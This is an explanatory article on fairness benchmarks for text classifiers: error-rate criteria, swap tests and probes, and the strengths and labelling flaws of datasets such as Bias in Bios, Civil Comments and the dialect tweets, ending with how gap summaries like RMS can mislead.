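# Fairness benchmarks for text classifiers and what they show about bias mitigation

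## What a fairness test of a text classifier can be asked to show

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Websites use classifiers to flag abusive comments, companies use them to tell pleased customers from angry ones, and recruiters use them to identify people's occupations from online biographies. Many classifiers make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. An abuse filter may remove harmless comments that mention gay people, or an occupation classifier may misclassify women who are surgeons. Engineers have many methods for reducing such differences, and they usually test these methods with a fairness benchmark. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which is a rule for computing a score. Testers can use about a dozen metrics with the same collection of biographies,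 and each metric measures something different. Readers therefore need to know what a metric compares before they can learn much from a score.

A protected attribute is a property, such as gender or race, on which a decision should not depend. In tests where a classifier predicts occupation from a biography, the attribute belongs to the person described, while in tests on tweets it usually belongs to the author. Tests of toxicity filters often include no information about the author and use only the groups that a comment mentions.

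### How gender gets in when nobody supplies it

A text classifier uses an encoder to turn the text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor to turn those numbers into a category. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write this as f(x) = c(h(x)), where x is the text, h the encoder and c the predictor.

The encoder can be very simple. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built occupation classifiers on several kinds of representation. The simplest, a "bag of words", has a slot for every word in the vocabulary. Each slot holds a 1 if the biography contains the word and a 0 if it does not. Another averages word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. The most complex comes from a neural network that processes the biography forwards and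 backwards and learns its representation during training. A classifier usually outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warn that this choice can drastically change a measurement of bias.

Training adjusts a text classifier until its predictions match the labels on a set of examples. Any word that improves the match gains influence, whether or not it should. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in a filter for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. The filter associated the word itself with toxicity and gave an unreasonably high toxicity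 score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

The obvious remedy is scrubbing, or deleting the words that reveal a person's group. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms". Their classifiers stayed about as accurate as before, and the differences between men and women shrank, though they remained large in some occupations. Many other parts of a biography also indicate gender. When the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the scrubbed text, it was right 65.5% of the time with a bag of words and 68.2% of the time with a neural network. Each occupation in the sample had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

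The words that carried the most weight in the network's guesses included "women", "husband" and "mother". Such words are proxies, meaning that they predict the protected attribute but are not the attribute itself. The occupation classifier seems to have relied on them too. After scrubbing, it gave the word "women" more attention in every occupation than it did when pronouns were present. Attention is a number that sets how much each word contributes to the representation, so this is indirect evidence about what drives a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that orchestras hang in front of auditioning musicians, which doesn't stop the jury from hearing their shoes.

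A network can encode an author's race even when race doesn't help with the task. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets, using data in which sentiment and race were unrelated. They could still recover the author's race from the network's representations 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The race labels were themselves estimates based on dialect and location.

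Proxies are a problem in other kinds of data as well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring the attribute, because other features encode the same information. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a case in which ignoring the attribute creates the unfairness. Suppose aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge that race. Adding race to a simple linear model prevents this, because the model can then discount the part of the preference for red that has nothing to do with driving. Proxies also complicate tests of current hiring tools. *PopResume* (2026) evaluates how language models screen résumés that do not state the applicant's gender or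 race.

### Error rates, and the criteria built on them

Suppose a company receives 800 applications for a management post, half from women and half from men, and uses a classifier to select which CVs a manager will read. Assume for now that somebody knows which applicants are qualified. The outcome might look like this, with invented numbers.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted (true positives) | 60 | 160 |
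| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 40 | 40 |
| Unqualified, accepted (false positives) | 30 | 20 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 270 | 180 |
| True positive rate | 60/100 = 60% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 30/300 = 10% | 20/200 = 10% |
| Share accepted | 90/400 = 22.5% | 180/400 = 45% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. If it accepts 60% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men, the TPR gap (women minus men) is −20 percentage points. If it accepts unqualified women and men at the same rate, the FPR gap is zero.

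With more than two categories, the tester computes the rates for each category. In the occupation data, the bag-of-words classifier with access to names and pronouns correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons.

Three common criteria of fairness use these quantities. Write Y for the truth (1 for qualified), Ŷ for the prediction (1 for accepted) and A for the protected attribute (0 for women, 1 for men). Demographic parity asks that the classifier accept the same share of each group, whatever the true labels:

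P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity asks for the same TPR in each group, which restricts the comparison to qualified applicants:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds asks for the same TPR and the same FPR:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The company's screener fails all of them. If an engineer raises the TPR for women to 80% and changes nothing else, the screener meets equal opportunity and equalized odds. It still fails demographic parity because more of the men in this pool count as qualified, so it accepts 180 men (45%) and 110 women (27.5%).

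Hardt and colleagues regard this as a fault in demographic parity. A perfect screener would accept exactly the 100 qualified women and the 200 qualified men, which would violate parity. A company could also satisfy parity by accepting the same percentage of each group, even if it chose carefully among the men and carelessly among the women. But Hardt and colleagues' argument depends on the true labels being correct. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Equal error rates measured against those records would leave the distortion in place. Likewise, if "qualified" means "rated highly by past managers", and those managers underrated women, a TPR of 80% for both groups does not measure how the screener treats the women whom the managers marked down.

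A fairness test can detect skew in a classifier's scores, but error rates don't show who is harmed, because that depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a toxicity filter that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If the website deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about gay life lose their comments. If moderators instead review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, the same people may have their comments published before everyone else's.

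### Where a repair can act

Mitigation means any change to the data, the training, the representations or the outputs that is intended to reduce bias. Dixon and colleagues changed the data by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing terms that the filter had wrongly learned to treat as signs of harmful text. Elazar and Goldberg changed the training by rewarding the encoder whenever a second network failed to recover the protected attribute. An engineer can also delete the parts of a trained model's representations that carry gender. Hardt and colleagues changed the outputs by setting a different threshold for each group, which requires the company to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision.

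Surveys usually divide bias mitigation methods into pre-processing, which changes the data, in-processing, which changes the training, and post-processing, which changes the outputs. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains that a team's options depend largely on its access. Pre-processing needs the training data but not necessarily the model, in-processing needs control of the training, and most post-processing works on any finished model. Of the 341 publications in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once.

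### What "the bias is gone" can mean

Suppose the company applies one of these methods to its screener and says that the bias is gone. The company might mean that the error rates are now equal, so that qualified women get through as often as qualified men, and unqualified women as often as unqualified men. To check this, a tester needs the decisions on many applicants, the gender of each, and a reliable record of who was qualified. The tester doesn't need to inspect the inside of the model or edit any CVs.

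The company might instead mean that an applicant's gender no longer affects the decision about them. To check this, a tester takes one woman's CV, changes only "Nancy" to "Neil" and "she" to "he", and runs the classifier again. If the prediction changes, the claim is false for her, whether or not she is qualified. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a toxicity model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Auditors of hiring tools similarly compare matched applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers fourteen language models, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and it had disappeared by 2026.

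Changing the words that indicate a person's group leaves out other things that might differ if the person had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the individual belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. If a woman had grown up as a man, for example, her CV might list a different career. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same distinction for biographies and note that swapping pronouns cannot show what the classifier would predict if the subject's gender had been different.

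The company could also mean that the encoder's representation of a CV no longer contains information about gender. To check this, the tester collects the lists of numbers that the encoder produces for many CVs and trains a probe, a separate classifier, to guess each applicant's gender from them. In Elazar and Goldberg's terms, the attribute has leaked if a probe can beat chance, and it is guarded if nobody can train a probe that does. This check doesn't use the screener's decisions, but it does require access to the inside of the model, which customers of a commercial service often lack.

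| Claim | What the tester compares | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates are equal across groups | Decisions with true labels, group by group | TPR and FPR gaps |
| A prediction does not change when the attribute changes | Two versions of the same text | Swap test |
| The attribute cannot be read from the representation | A probe's accuracy with chance | Probing for leakage |

Orgad and Belinkov similarly sort metrics for gender bias into those that measure performance against correct labels, those that measure the effect of gender on predictions, and those that examine internal representations. They want researchers to report more metrics of a model's behaviour on a task, because those point to a harm. For example, a TPR gap in a CV filter means the company overlooks qualified women. If a model's internal representations place male names closer to "career" than female names, the effect on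 applicants is unclear. Yet a third of the papers they reviewed reported only internal measures.

### Where the tests came from

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in 2016, with credit scores as their case study, and Kusner and colleagues added counterfactual fairness a year later. Dixon and colleagues then applied the comparison of error rates to text, using 77,000 artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates. Two large collections of real writing followed in 2019: the biographies of *Bias in Bios* and the online comments of Borkan and colleagues, now known as Civil Comments. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers, found 26 metrics that compare a model's performance across groups, and showed that 22 were variants of three general formulas.

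More recently, researchers have also used the biographies in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tried to remove its reliance on gender by switching off internal features that a person had judged irrelevant to predicting profession. They found those features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into components a person can often interpret. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned this procedure into an automatic score for the autoencoders. In June 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* still used the professors and nurses to compare methods by accuracy on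 profession, leakage of gender, and accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier handled worst.

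## Choosing a test dataset

To compare a classifier's error rates for two groups, a tester needs each example's text, its correct category (the task label), and the group of the person concerned (the group label). Few public datasets have all three. *FairLib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a software library for fairness tests, explains that only a small share of datasets come with group labels and that adding them can be difficult. Data on high-stakes decisions are especially scarce. Elazar and Goldberg wanted texts connected with credit, insurance or hiring, but they knew of no public dataset that met their needs and used tweets instead.

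Swap tests and probes need less, since neither requires task labels.

The origin of a dataset's group labels usually matters more than its size, although size is the easiest thing to compare. A pronoun in a biography is fairly good evidence of someone's gender, but an estimate of race based on where a person lives and how they write is much less reliable, which limits what a test can show even if there are millions of examples.

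### Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with two capitalised words, as a name would, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and merged some variants, so an economics professor counts as a professor. They removed duplicates by comparing names and occupations. This left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

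The first sentence of each biography supplies the occupation label, and the classifier receives only the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues give an invented example that opens with "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The label is "nurse", and the classifier must predict this from the later sentences, which mention her degree and her experience in patient support. The researchers could therefore label hundreds of thousands of texts without reading them.

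The job title can still appear later in the text, though. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses the biographies of attorneys and paralegals, and warns that the task becomes trivial when a biography contains "attorney", "lawyer" or "paralegal". The researchers had a language model edit those words out. A tester who leaves them in may underestimate bias, because the classifier can rely on them instead of on gender.

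The gender labels are based on the pronouns in each biography. People usually write their own online biographies in the third person, so De-Arteaga and colleagues call the labels "(likely) self-identified" gender, though they cannot be sure who wrote each text. *MultiContrievers* (2024) reports labelling 20 random biographies by hand and agreeing with the dataset every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if one label in ten were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 12% of the time.

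This method leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman, and it provides no information about race. *What's in a Name?* (2019) estimates race from names. It averages the probability that a person is white given their first name and the probability given their last name, then uses that average to draw a label at random. Two people with identical names can therefore get different labels, and a test on these labels can only detect differences between groups of names. *BIOS dataset* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2024) lists a version with four groups that combine gender with wealth.

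De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 25% for testing, with the same mix of occupations in each part. They wanted a large test set because some occupations contain very few men or very few women. But the dataset has only 1,406 rappers, compared with 118,400 professors, so the test set contains about 350 rappers. The TPR for the rarer gender among them is calculated from even fewer biographies.

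Gender and occupation are also related in this dataset. According to *TaCo* (2023), someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess their gender with 62% accuracy. A probe that reaches 62% may therefore have learned nothing about gender beyond what the occupation reveals.

#### Why the copies differ in size

Microsoft, where several of the dataset's creators worked, distributes a program that rebuilds the dataset by downloading and extracting the biographies, which it estimates takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. Each record includes the full biography and a version with explicit signs of gender removed, so a tester can compare a classifier's results on the two. Many researchers skip the download and use a ready-made copy, which is slightly smaller because some biographies were no longer available when other researchers rebuilt the dataset.

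| Version | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2019 | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 | 397,340 |
| Copy on Hugging Face | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 | 396,189 |
| Copy in *MUtE*, 2026 | 255,710 | 39,369 | 98,344 | 393,423 |

The published explanations don't fully match these numbers. According to a note on the Hugging Face copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, 5,557 biographies were unavailable, yet the copy has only 1,151 fewer than the original. Its validation set is slightly larger than the original one, so missing biographies can't be the only difference. *MUtE* (2026), which presents a method for erasing concepts from representations, gives a total of 399,423, but its three parts add up to 393,423.

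Differences of about 1% between copies of a dataset are unlikely to change a classifier's overall accuracy much, but they matter more for a rare occupation, where a few people can shift the true positive rate. A tester should therefore report the number of rows in each part of the dataset and compare methods on the same copy.

One of the smaller versions, *medical-bios*, has 10,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. In 100 of them, annotators marked the words that show the person's occupation. A tester can use those marks to check whether a classifier relies on the same words as a human reader.

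### Civil Comments

Civil Comments is a common choice for testing toxicity filters. Many papers call it "Jigsaw", after the Google unit that created it. Borkan and colleagues collected 1,804,875 comments from online forums and asked crowd raters, people who label data online, to rate each one "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". A comment was toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a discussion. About 8% of the comments counted as toxic.

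For 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded which groups the text mentioned. They answered the question "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a fixed list, and answered similar questions about sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Raters can catch mentions that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage", which refers to gay people without using the word "gay".

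Most comments mention no group, so Borkan and colleagues used models trained on earlier rounds of labels to select some of the comments for raters to label. This gave the raters more group mentions to label, but the 450,000 comments are not a random sample of forum discussion. They probably include too few of the indirect mentions that the models failed to recognise.

The group labels describe whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Suppose a gay man writes about his wedding and a stranger replies with an insult about gay people. Both comments get the same group label. Because the dataset doesn't record who wrote each comment, a high false positive rate for this group doesn't confirm that gay users lose more of their comments. Nor can the dataset show whether a filter is harsher on Black users than on white users.

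The groups also differ greatly in size and in how often the comments about them are toxic.

| Group mentioned | Comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.38% |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.77% |

The share of comments that are toxic differs so much between groups that even a perfect filter would violate demographic parity, so error rates are a better measure of fairness on this dataset. Only about 290 of the comments that mention heterosexual people are toxic, which leaves few examples for estimating the true positive rate for that group.

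Many comments mention more than one group, so the tester must decide where to count them. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) kept only comments whose gender labels had high agreement among the raters, and assigned comments that mentioned both men and women to the gender with the higher agreement. A comment about a married couple might therefore count as a comment about women. Another team might discard that comment or count it under both genders, and would then measure gaps between different sets of comments.

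### The dialect tweets

Some tests require data on each author's demographic group. Many researchers use a collection of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. A statistical method predicted race from each author's location and the words in the tweet, since users weren't asked to report it. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with a prediction confidence above 80%. They treated African-American English as a stand-in for Black authors and Standard American English for white authors.

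Elazar and Goldberg created the sentiment labels automatically too. They labeled a tweet positive if it contained an emoji from a list of positive ones, and negative if it contained an emoji from a list of negative ones. They discarded tweets with both kinds and deleted the emojis from the rest, so that the classifier had to infer the sentiment from the words. They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, with equal numbers for each race and each sentiment. Later papers call this task "Moji". The version in *MUtE* has 160,000 tweets for training, 8,000 for validation and 7,996 for testing.

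The race labels depend partly on the tweets' words, which makes the results hard to interpret. When Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict race directly from the tweets, it was right 83.9% of the time. But the labelling method had used those same words to assign the labels, so the network was partly recovering the labelling rule. Elazar and Goldberg call the data "an extreme case" in which language strongly predicts the protected attribute.

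Suppose a sentiment classifier makes more mistakes on tweets with the "Black" label. It may be bad at understanding African-American English. It may also have picked up other signs of race and treat Black authors differently however they write. To separate these explanations, a tester would need many tweets in Standard American English by Black authors. In this dataset, such tweets are likely to carry the wrong label or to fall below the 80% threshold. The dataset can therefore support a claim that a classifier handles one dialect worse than another, but not a claim about race apart from dialect. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses related data and lists the attribute as "dialect", which is more accurate.

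The sentiment labels are also unreliable. A network that Elazar and Goldberg trained for the task was right only 67.4% of the time, and they found that many of the tweets it got wrong were ambiguous. The network classified "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy" as positive, but the tweet was labeled negative because of an emoji that had been deleted from the text. Some of the errors in a fairness test on this data are therefore errors in the labels.

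### PAN16, Trustpilot and FairLex

Three other datasets take their group labels from outside the text or cover a specialised field.

PAN16 has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 Twitter users. Annotators looked up each user on LinkedIn and judged their gender from their name and photograph, leaving out unclear cases. They took age from a published date of birth or estimated it from the year the user started a degree. Since these labels don't depend on the tweets, PAN16 avoids the circularity of the dialect data. Elazar and Goldberg used 160,000 of its tweets for training and 10,000 for development. Their task was to predict whether a tweet had originally mentioned another user, which should have little to do with gender or age.

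The main weakness of PAN16 is its small number of writers. Its many training tweets come from at most 436 people. If tweets by the same person appear in both the training and test data, a probe can appear to detect gender by recognising individual writing styles. To prevent this, a tester should put all of a person's tweets in either the training data or the test data.

Trustpilot is a website where customers review companies, and researchers have collected reviews by users who gave their gender, age and location in their profiles. These self-reported labels are better evidence than guesses based on photographs, but they cover only people who chose to fill in a profile. Han and colleagues' FairLib library uses the reviews for part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The reviews also have star ratings, so they can be used for sentiment tests.

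FairLex (2022) is a collection of court cases in five languages from the European Court of Human Rights, the United States, Switzerland and China. Depending on the court, the group labels cover gender, age, region, language or area of law. Area of law is a property of the case, so a performance gap between areas doesn't show unequal treatment of people. Because courts also write much of the text, FairLex is better suited to testing how a model handles different kinds of cases than how it handles different people's writing.

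### Faults the datasets share

#### Two genders and one language

Bias in Bios and PAN16 label people only as men or women. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Civil Comments also has labels for transgender people and other genders, but its transgender group has only 2,499 comments, less than a twentieth as many as its female group. An equal score for men and women doesn't measure how a classifier treats people outside those categories.

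Apart from FairLex, the datasets for these tests are mainly in English. For *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2021), which covers three Indian languages, the researchers couldn't find suitable biographies in Common Crawl, so they translated English ones with Google Translate. A translated test set still describes the careers of people with English biographies, and Google Translate may add gender bias of its own. Results from English may also not carry over to other languages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, point out that bias appears differently in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, the form of a job title often reveals the person's gender, so deleting pronouns would hide much less of that information than in English.

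#### Uncertain labels

Even a careful label involves a choice when someone has more than one occupation. A surgeon who also teaches may introduce herself as a professor, and a classifier that answers "surgeon" then counts as wrong. If such errors are random, they lower measured accuracy for everyone, but if they are more common in one group, they distort the TPR gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on LinkedIn that found women were more modest than men about their accomplishments. If this is also true of the biographies, women's texts may contain fewer clues to their occupations, and part of the TPR gap may come from the way people write about themselves. The gap would still matter to the women a classifier overlooks, but the remedy might be different.

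The toxicity labels depend on the raters' opinions. Borkan and colleagues note that their method assumes reliable labels, a significant assumption that doesn't always hold. They collected several ratings for each comment, which reduces the effect of one careless rater but doesn't help if most raters share a prejudice.

#### Age, and overlap with training data

The biographies date from 2014 to 2018, and the dialect tweets are older. Job descriptions have changed since then, and so have the words people use for themselves and each other. A filter that does well on old comments may fail on newer insults or terms that a group has since adopted for itself.

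Old public data also raises the possibility of contamination, meaning that the test examples were in a model's training data. The risk is especially high for Bias in Bios because its biographies come from Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use to train language models. Even the word embeddings in the original 2019 experiments came from Common Crawl, though from a different part of it. The full web page includes the sentence "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" directly before the text used in the test. A model trained on that page might reproduce her memorized occupation instead of inferring it from the test text, and a TPR gap could partly reflect whose biographies the model memorized best.

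There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with the biographies, the comments or the tweets. The closest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), which reports a contamination check on four other collections of test items about social bias, including BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The check, called Min-K% Prob, looks at the words in a text to which a model assigns the lowest probability. If even these words have a fairly high probability, the model has probably seen the text before. The researchers found no suspicious examples, though they acknowledge that no such method can rule out contamination. The result is only mildly reassuring for Bias in Bios, because its biographies come straight from the web, whereas BBQ's questions were written for a test. Someone testing a language model on the biographies should run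 a similar check.

### What researchers use now

Fairness research has partly moved away from classifiers. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues narrowed 137 candidate datasets to 16 that were well documented, relevant to current research and designed mainly for testing fairness. They sort fairness datasets into two families. Counterfactual datasets contain sentences that differ only in a detail such as a person's gender or race. Prompt-based datasets ask a language model to complete a sentence or answer a question. A large collection of real texts with task and group labels fits neither description, so someone who relied on the survey alone could easily overlook the data needed to compare a classifier's error rates between groups.

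Researchers still use the older datasets, and many recent papers use Bias in Bios. In 2026, Kher and colleagues gave 30,000 of its biographies to 16 language models and asked them to choose among all 28 occupations. They also used results from 56 language models on 2,000 prompts from Civil Comments, with race as the protected attribute. *MUtE* uses Bias in Bios, the dialect tweets and Civil Comments to test the removal of concepts from representations.

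A dataset's name is no longer a good guide to how difficult the test is. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses about 19,600 biographies and has the model choose between the correct occupation and one alternative, so random guessing would be right half the time. With all 28 occupations, random guessing would be right less than 4% of the time, although a model that always answered "professor" would score about 30%. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses a "lightweight" version of the dataset. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) pairs a mostly male occupation with a mostly female one and tests only on members of the minority gender in each.

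These choices suit the papers' different purposes, but the resulting accuracies and gaps are not comparable. Selection can also leave much less data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* needed paralegal biographies that didn't name the profession and could be rewritten as male, female or neutral, and only 291 in the validation and test sets qualified. The Hugging Face copy has about 620 paralegal biographies in those two sets, estimated from paralegals' share of the whole dataset, so selection may have removed more than half.

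### Matching a dataset to a question

The tester should first decide whose demographic group matters: the person a text describes, the people it mentions, or its author. The tester should then check how closely the dataset's task resembles the real decision. For a company that screens CVs, Bias in Bios comes closest, but its labels record the jobs people say they have and don't show who is qualified for a management post. A small gap between groups on the biographies therefore can't establish that the company's screener is fair. The company would also need to test the screener on its own applications.

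| Question | Dataset | Source of the group label | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a classifier recognise men and women in the same occupation equally well? | Bias in Bios | Pronouns in the biography | Results for race or for non-binary people, or whether someone is qualified |
| Does a filter wrongly flag comments about a group? | Civil Comments | Raters' judgement of whom the comment mentions | How the filter treats authors from that group |
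| Does a sentiment classifier handle African-American English worse than Standard American English? | Dialect tweets ("Moji") | Author's location and the words of the tweet | An effect of race separate from dialect |
| Do a model's representations reveal an author's gender or age? | PAN16 | LinkedIn profiles | Results for a broad population, since it has only 436 users |
| Does a model work equally well on reviews by men and women, or by younger and older people? | Trustpilot | Details in users' own profiles | Results for people who leave their profiles blank |
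| Does a legal classifier work equally well across regions, languages or parties to a case? | FairLex | Information about the case and the people in it | How the model handles those people's own writing |

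## Computing the gaps between groups

### The gap for one occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate a TPR gap for each occupation by subtracting the men's TPR from the women's. The bag-of-words classifier with access to names and pronouns correctly classified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, so its gap for surgeons is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points.

This gap changes the mix of people the classifier finds. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. To get their share of the surgeons the classifier finds, multiply each gender's share of the occupation by its TPR, then divide the women's result by the total:

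(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.0796 / 0.6859 = 0.116

Women are therefore only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier identified, or one woman for every 7.6 men, compared with one for every 5.8 men in the test set. De-Arteaga and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that the minority gender's share always falls in this way when that gender also has the lower TPR. They say that the classifier "compounds" the imbalance.

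The 11.6% figure covers only real surgeons. A recruiter who searches for surgeons would also get people the classifier had mislabelled as surgeons, such as physicians, whom the TPR doesn't count. If most of the mislabelled people were men, the recruiter's list would be even more male than the calculation suggests. A tester needs the FPR gap to check this.

The imbalance can also grow with repeated use. If each search covers only the people the previous search found, and the two TPRs stay the same, the women's share falls from 14.6% to 11.6%, then to 9.2% and 7.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds for their neural network, letting the gap change with the share of women, and the imbalances grew over time. This scenario is close to a worst case, because new people enter a real profession every year and most of them have not been through the same classifier.

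Surgeons fit a pattern across the 28 occupations. The classifiers were better at recognising women in occupations where most people are women, and better at recognising men where most are men. When the text included gender words, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged word embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. It was lower but still clearly positive after scrubbing. The correlation doesn't measure how large the gaps are, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged.

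A gap is also hard to interpret without the two rates behind it. If the classifier had found 23.5% of female surgeons and 40% of male ones, the gap would still be −16.5 points, but women would be only 9.1% of the surgeons found. How much the classifier changes women's share depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. But Czarnowska and colleagues point out that ratios can make a tiny difference look enormous when both rates are low. An error rate of 2% is twice an error rate of 1%, but it affects only one more person in a hundred. It is therefore safest to report both rates.

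### From many gaps to one number

An occupation classifier has 28 TPR gaps, but people who compare classifiers usually want one number. The way they summarize the gaps can determine which classifier looks fairer. The example below uses real rates for surgeons and invented rates for two other occupations.

| Occupation | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.545 | 0.71 | −0.165 |
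| Nurse | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Teacher | 0.62 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

The simplest summary is the mean of the three gaps, (−0.165 + 0.10 + 0.02) / 3 = −0.015. The classifier misses many female surgeons and many male nurses, but these two gaps nearly cancel out, so the mean makes it look as if the classifier treats women and men almost equally. A signed mean is especially misleading for Bias in Bios, because its gaps tend to be negative in mostly male occupations and positive in mostly female ones.

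The root mean square (RMS) avoids the cancellation. The tester squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root:

√((0.165² + 0.10² + 0.02²) / 3) = √0.01254 = 0.112

Squaring removes the sign and gives large gaps more weight. For comparison, the mean absolute gap is 0.095. The RMS gap can still be low when one class has a large gap. If a classifier had a gap of 0.5 in one occupation and none in the other 27, its RMS gap would be 0.094, lower than in the example above, although its maximum gap would be 0.5.

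The RMS gap also gives every occupation equal weight, so the 350 or so rappers in the test set count as much as nearly 30,000 professors. That makes sense if the aim is to protect people in small occupations, but the gaps for those occupations are the noisiest, and noise tends to push the RMS upwards.

Worst-group accuracy measures performance rather than a difference between groups. The tester calculates accuracy for each combination of class and group, then reports the lowest. Accuracy within one combination, such as female surgeons, equals the TPR because everyone in it belongs to the class. The worst group in the example is female surgeons, at 54.5%.

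The distinction matters because an engineer could remove the surgeon gap by making the classifier worse for men, so that it finds only 54.5% of male surgeons, the same share as for women.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean gap | −0.015 | +0.040 |
| Mean gap, ignoring sign | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| RMS gap | 0.112 | 0.059 |
| Maximum gap, ignoring sign | 0.165 | 0.10 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 54.5% | 54.5% |

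The RMS gap falls by almost half, although the classifier identifies no more women than before. Worst-group accuracy stays the same because results for female surgeons have not improved. The signed mean moves further from zero because no opposite gap now offsets the one for nurses. Conversely, raising all six TPRs by five points would raise worst-group accuracy to 59.5% and leave every gap unchanged. Anyone who reports an RMS gap should therefore also report worst-group accuracy, or at least the TPRs.

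### Attributes with more than two values

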